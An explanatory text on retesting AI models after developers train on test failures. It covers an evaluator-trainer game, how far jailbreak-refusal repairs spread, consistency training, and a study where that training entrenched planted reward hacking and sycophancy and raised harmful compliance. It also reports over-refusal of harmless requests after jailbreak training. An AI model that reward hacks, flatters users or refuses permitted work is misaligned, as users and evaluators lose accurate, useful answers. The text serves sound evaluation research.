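When a test finds failures, the developer usually trains the model to remove them, which changes what the next score means. At first the test inputs are a sample of what users might send, so a model that fails on 10% of them probably fails on about 10% of similar inputs too. After the developer trains the model on the test inputs, it may pass all of them and still fail on 10% of similar inputs.

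If a model has been trained on the test inputs, retesting it on new ones solves that problem. But developers can also train on the measure itself, for example by rewarding the model whenever its answers agree with each other. The model may then learn to give consistent answers on new inputs too, without making fewer errors.

### A game between evaluator and trainer

Wang, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026), in *The Evaluation Game*, describe training on test inputs as a game between an evaluator and a trainer. In each round, the evaluator sends the model a batch of prompts meant to make it misbehave. The trainer adds these prompts and some variants to the training data, then fine-tunes the model before the next round. The evaluator can't see the trainer's data or methods, and the trainer can't see prompts that the evaluator hasn't sent.

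Each prompt is a point in a space where similar prompts lie close together, as with embeddings. Training on a prompt $s$ repairs the model at every point closer to $s$ than a distance $\varepsilon$, the coverage radius. If $D_n$ is the trainer's data at the start of round $n$, the repaired region is

$$V_\varepsilon(D_n) = \bigcup_{s\in D_n} B(s,\varepsilon),$$

where $B(s,\varepsilon)$ contains the points within $\varepsilon$ of $s$. The miss ratio is the share of the evaluator's batch $E_n$ that lies outside this region:

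$$r_n = \frac{|E_n \setminus V_\varepsilon(D_n)|}{|E_n|}.$$

The evaluator wins if the miss ratio stays above an agreed level for an agreed number of rounds.

The simplest case that Wang and colleagues solve puts the prompts on a circle of circumference 1. The evaluator has $p$ equally spaced points and sends one per round, in order. The trainer can make variants of any point it already has by moving it a multiple of $1/q$ around the circle. With $p=5$ and $q=3$, the evaluator sends 0, 1/5, 2/5, 3/5 and 4/5, and the trainer can move points by 1/3 or 2/3. The trainer's variants never land exactly on a new evaluator point. The closest they come is

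$$\frac{\gcd(p,q)}{pq} = \frac{1}{15},$$

which is, for example, the distance between 1/3 and 2/5.

If $\varepsilon$ is 1/15 or less, the variants are useless, and the trainer has to wait for each of the five points to arrive. The miss ratio is 1 for five rounds and then 0. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.08, slightly more than 1/15, the trainer can finish sooner:

| Round | Evaluator sends | Miss ratio | Trainer adds |
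|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1/5 | 1 | 1/5, 2/3 and 13/15 |
| 2 | 2/5 | 1 | 2/5 |
| 3 | 3/5 | 0 | nothing needed |

Moving 0 and 1/5 by 2/3 gives the points 2/3 and 13/15. These are 1/15 from 3/5 and 4/5 respectively, so the trainer repairs the model at both points before the evaluator reaches them. A trainer who also adds 1/3 in round 0 needs only two misses.

The miss ratio ends at 0 in both cases, but the model may still fail elsewhere on the circle. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.06 and the trainer has added only the evaluator's five points. The repaired region is then five arcs of length 0.12, which together cover 60% of the circle. A prompt drawn at random from the circle would fall outside this region 40% of the time, and an evaluator who kept reusing the same five points would never detect any failures there.

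The exact threshold matters less, because it depends on arithmetic structure that real prompts lack. If the evaluator had six points instead of five, some variants would land exactly on those points, and a trainer who made every possible variant would need only two misses, however small $\varepsilon$ was. Wang and colleagues haven't solved the game for more complicated spaces. The question of how far a repair spreads from the prompts used to make it does carry over to language models.

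### How far a repair spreads

Researchers fine-tuned three models of seven or eight billion parameters to refuse 47 jailbreak prompts, in about 34 passes through the set. They then collected ten replies to each of 2,999 other jailbreak prompts and had another model judge which replies were refusals.

| Model | Refusals before | Refusals after |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29.9% | 80.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 12.1% | 85.6% |
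| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.5% | 73.6% |

The repaired models refused prompts close to the 47 training prompts most often and distant ones less often. With the embedding that showed this most clearly, the best-fitting curve was level near the training prompts, fell over a middle range and then levelled off again. The repair was therefore local, but its effect declined gradually instead of stopping at a sharp edge as in the circle model. The models refused at most one in 30 harmless requests, so they hadn't started refusing everything, and their scores on a general exam changed by no more than two percentage points.

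The averages in the table make the repair look broader than it was, because Wang and colleagues chose 2,615 of the 2,999 prompts for being relatively close to the training prompts and only 384 at random. That selection made sense for studying the effect of distance, but the averages don't estimate how often the models would refuse jailbreaks in general. A tester who wants that figure has to measure refusal at each distance and weight the results by how often prompts at that distance are expected in use.

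The experiment is also limited as evidence about distance because it used small models, one set of training prompts and one judge. The strength of the relation depended heavily on the embedding. For Mistral, the statistical evidence was overwhelming with one embedding and modest with another. The curves show the refusal rate after training, not the increase, so part of the slope may have existed before training. Distant prompts may also differ from near ones in length or topic, and either difference could affect refusal. A tester can reduce these last two problems by running the original model on the same prompts and comparing the change in refusal rate at each distance.

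### Training on the measure

The consistency function from the earlier section on contradictions can be a training objective as well as a test. Consistency training rewards a model for giving the same answer to related inputs. The target answer usually comes from the model itself, so nobody has to write correct answers.

Training a model on a consistency test can spoil the test as a measure. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly when asked directly, but switches to a wrong answer on 20 of those 80 if the user suggests one. It gives the same wrong answer both times on the 20 questions it gets wrong, so it contradicts itself on 20 questions in total. Training can produce a perfect consistency score in two ways. If the model learns to keep its direct answers, it gets 80 questions right with or without the user's suggestion. If it learns to give the suggested answers even when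 asked directly, it gets only 60 right.

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, trained in the first direction. They took a clean prompt $x$, recorded the model's answer $y$, and made an altered prompt $\tilde x$ by adding something that shouldn't affect the answer, such as the user's opinion or a role-playing story around a harmful request. They compared two methods. Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) fine-tunes the model to answer $\tilde x$ with $y$ by minimising $-\ln p_\theta(y\mid\tilde x)$, where $\theta$ are the model's parameters. Activation consistency training (ACT) instead trains the model's activations on $\tilde x$ to match the original model's activations on $x$.

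The table gives their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model that has since been superseded. They trained separate versions against sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong, and against jailbreaks. The first row covers the sycophancy versions, and the rest cover the jailbreak versions.

| Test | Original | BCT | ACT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Didn't adopt the user's wrong answer | 86.0% | 89.2% | 86.7% |
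| Jailbreaks that worked, ClearHarm | 67.8% | 2.9% | 52.2% |
| Jailbreaks that worked, WildguardTest | 47.2% | 8.4% | 24.0% |
| Harmless requests answered, XSTest | 89.5% | 77.9% | 81.4% |
| Harmless requests answered, WildJailbreak | 98.1% | 73.1% | 95.2% |

BCT almost eliminated successful jailbreaks on ClearHarm, but the model also stopped answering about a quarter of the harmless requests in WildJailbreak. A tester who repeated only the jailbreak test would have missed this drop in answered requests. The WildJailbreak requests were written to look harmful, so the drop on ordinary messages would probably be much smaller. The two harmless sets are also small, with 86 and 105 requests. Irpan and colleagues expect adding harmless requests to the training data would fix most of the problem, and some of their other training settings gave a milder trade-off.

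The jailbreak tests mixed types that the model had seen in training with types it hadn't, so the combined figure of 2.9% can't show how much of the improvement would remain against new types alone. A retest has to report separate figures for seen and unseen types.

Irpan and colleagues trained only on harmful requests that the model already refused in their clean form. They warn that without this filter, the method could make a model consistently unsafe.

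### Repairs that look alike on a fixed test

BCT uses answers recorded before training starts. Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, argue that this teaches the model the wording of those answers and not the general behaviour. In their version, the model writes a new reply $y$ to the altered prompt at every training step. A frozen copy of the original model sees the clean prompt and gives its own probability for each token of that reply. Training reduces the difference

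$$\delta_t = \ln \pi_\theta(y_t\mid y_{<t},\tilde x) - \ln \pi_T(y_t\mid y_{<t},x),$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_T$ is the frozen copy and $y_{<t}$ is the reply up to token $t$. The model therefore gets feedback on what it writes now, which changes as training proceeds.

When the user suggested a wrong answer, three models adopted it 15.4% of the time on average before training, 11.2% after BCT and 8.1% after the new method.

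The jailbreak results matter more for retesting. On a fixed set of 100 new harmful requests, both methods cut the share of successful attacks against Qwen3-4B from 32% to 0%. Han and colleagues then trained a new attacker against each repaired model, as in the frozen-opponent tests described earlier. This attacker succeeded on about 12% of new requests against the BCT version and on none against the other, a difference that did not show up on the fixed test. Zero failures in 100 tests only puts the failure rate below about 3%, and only for attacks like those in the set.

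The paper gives conflicting average attack success rates for BCT under the trained attacker. The results section gives about 5%, the abstract implies 13%, and the introduction gives 87%, which is probably the share of attacks that failed. The figures for the individual models are consistent with 5%.

A low attack success rate isn't enough, because a model can reach one by losing the ability to give useful answers. After jailbreak training with BCT, gpt-oss-20b resisted the trained attacker about as well as the version trained with the new method. But it also refused far too many harmless requests, and its accuracy fell below 10% on each of three tests of general ability.

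### Flaws that consistency training strengthens

In the experiments so far, the model's answer to the clean prompt was usually good. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (Africa and Mani, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, tested what happens when the model already has a flaw. The researchers built 108 model organisms from seven open models and applied seven kinds of consistency training. Besides BCT and ACT, these included training the model on whichever of its three answers it was most confident in, and training it on its revision of its own draft.

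Three of the planted flaws (reward hacking, emergent misalignment and sycophancy) responded in different ways. Reward hacking means scoring well by exploiting a gap in how a task is graded, for example by writing a program that hard-codes the expected test outputs instead of solving the problem. Emergent misalignment is harmful behaviour that narrow fine-tuning causes on unrelated questions. To plant sycophancy, Africa and Mani trained models on conversations in which users gave the correct greatest common divisor of two numbers and the model confirmed it. These models also confirmed wrong answers, such as 8 for 48 and 18.

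The table shows how often consistency training made each flaw rarer, and how BCT and ACT changed the share of replies that showed it.

| Flaw | Runs in which it became rarer | Change with BCT (points) | Change with ACT (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | 63% | −48.5 | −55.2 |
| Emergent misalignment | 72% | −17.5 | −17.2 |
| Sycophancy | 25% | +10.0 | +18.8 |

The first column covers many methods and models, and results varied widely between runs. The rise in sycophancy across all runs is very unlikely to be due to chance, but the rise for BCT alone could be. A fourth flaw, reliance on misleading words in restaurant reviews, became rarer in about half of the runs.

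These results seem to contradict those for Gemini, where the same two methods slightly reduced sycophancy. Africa and Mani attribute the difference to the starting model. Gemini's answers to clean prompts were mostly free of sycophancy, so copying them helped. The organisms had already learned to flatter, and their own answers were often sycophantic. Most of the rise in sycophancy came from base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions or please human raters. In a comparison of Llama models, sycophancy rose by 19.8 points in the base versions and fell by 0.2 in the instruction-tuned ones. A developer who starts from an ordinary chat model therefore has less reason to worry about this effect.

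Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training removes behaviours that vary from one answer to the next and strengthens those that stay the same. Sycophantic replies followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise, whereas reward hacks took many forms. But in a control experiment, they fine-tuned each model on one of its own answers to each prompt, without selecting or revising the answers, and reward hacking still fell by 7.1 points while sycophancy barely changed. Some of the benefit therefore came from fine-tuning on the model's own text rather than from consistency. Africa and Mani don't claim to have a full causal account.

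Consistency training also made the organisms more likely to help with harmful requests, though none of the training had aimed at this. On StrongREJECT, which scores how much a model helps with such requests from 0 to 1, the organisms averaged 0.003 before consistency training and 0.113 after it. The score rose in 489 of 494 runs. A developer who retested only the planted flaw would have recorded many of these runs as successful repairs.

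The flaws were planted, so natural ones might respond differently. Model size may also matter, since in single runs with 70-billion-parameter models, emergent misalignment disappeared but reward hacking increased. Retesting a small version of a model is therefore a poor substitute for retesting the one people will use.

### A retesting protocol

These experiments, together with the earlier results on opponents and consistency, suggest the following procedure for a tester:

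1. Before the first test, divide the secret inputs into batches and plan to use one batch per round.
2. After each repair, get a list of everything the developer trained on, including inputs, relations between answers, attackers and judge models.
3. Run the original and the repaired model on new inputs at several distances from the repair.
4. Check relations between answers that the developer didn't use in training.
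5. Train a new opponent against the repaired model.
6. Test harmless requests, general ability and flaws that the repair didn't target.
7. Give the developer only as much feedback as the next repair needs.

An input stays secret only until the tester sends it to a system the developer can monitor. Wang and colleagues assume the developer sees every prompt the tester sends, which is realistic when the model runs on the developer's own servers. The tester should treat those inputs as used, even if the developer promises not to train on them, or run the test on a copy of the model that the developer can't observe.

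As an example of step 3, suppose a shop's AI agent gives refunds that break the shop's rules whenever a customer claims to be a manager. The developer trains the agent on 50 messages that make this claim, and the tester then compares how it handles four groups of inputs.

| Inputs | Failures before repair | Failures after repair |
|---|---|---|
| The 50 training messages | 100% | 0% |
| The same messages reworded | 90% | 10% |
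| A claim to be a manager in a new setting, such as a cancelled booking | 80% | 40% |
| A claim to another kind of authority, such as being a police officer | 60% | 60% |

The repair taught the agent about managers but not about false authority in general. If the last three groups make up 10%, 30% and 60% of customers' false claims, the failure rate on such claims has fallen from 69% to 49%. A retest with the original messages would have suggested a fall to 0%. Grouping inputs by what has changed also avoids relying on a single embedding distance, which may miss the difference that affects the model's behavior.

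Running the original and repaired models on the same inputs makes small changes easier to detect and shows whether the repair caused new failures. If a repair fixes 30 of 200 inputs and breaks 10 others, the number of failures falls by 20. If these changes were due to chance alone, the difference would have a standard error of about $\sqrt{30+10}\approx6.3$, so the improvement is probably real. The 10 new failures still need attention because they may share a cause.

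Step 4 protects the consistency measure. As described earlier, training a small model on forecasting made it more consistent on some relations but less on negation. A tester can set aside some relations in advance, as developers set aside data, and never tell the developer which ones. Where correct answers exist, the tester should also report accuracy.

The last step is needed because even a secret test leaks information through its results. Suppose a test has $n$ randomly drawn secret inputs, and the developer submits a series of repaired models and learns only whether each one passed. After $k$ results, there are at most $2^k$ different series of answers the developer could have received, and the final model can depend on the secret inputs only through that series. A standard inequality for averages, due to Wassily Hoeffding, then guarantees with 95% confidence that the final model's measured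 failure rate is within

$$t=\sqrt{\frac{\ln 40 + k\ln 2}{2n}}$$

of its true rate on the same source. With 1,000 inputs, $t$ is 4.3 percentage points if the developer has received no results, 7.3 after ten and 19 after a hundred. Exact scores leak more. A count of failures out of 1,000 has 1,001 possible values, so ten exact scores can reveal as much as a hundred passes and fails. These are worst cases, and a developer who isn't trying to exploit the results will usually learn much less from them.

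Some methods keep a secret test useful for longer. Wang and colleagues mention the Ladder, which Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt designed for public leaderboards. It reports a new score only if that score clearly beats the previous best. Wang and colleagues also cite work by Cynthia Dwork and colleagues that uses techniques from privacy research to answer a very large number of questions about held-out data while keeping the answers valid.

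Limiting feedback can leave a developer unaware of failures that need repair. If a test shows that a model helps with a dangerous task, keeping the example secret to protect the test would be irresponsible. The tester can disclose the example in full, remove it and everything similar from the secret set, and write replacements. For less serious failures, it may be enough to describe the kind of situation and the likely cause. The developer then has to write new training examples, and the tester can still use the secret inputs to check whether the repair works on examples the developer didn't write.
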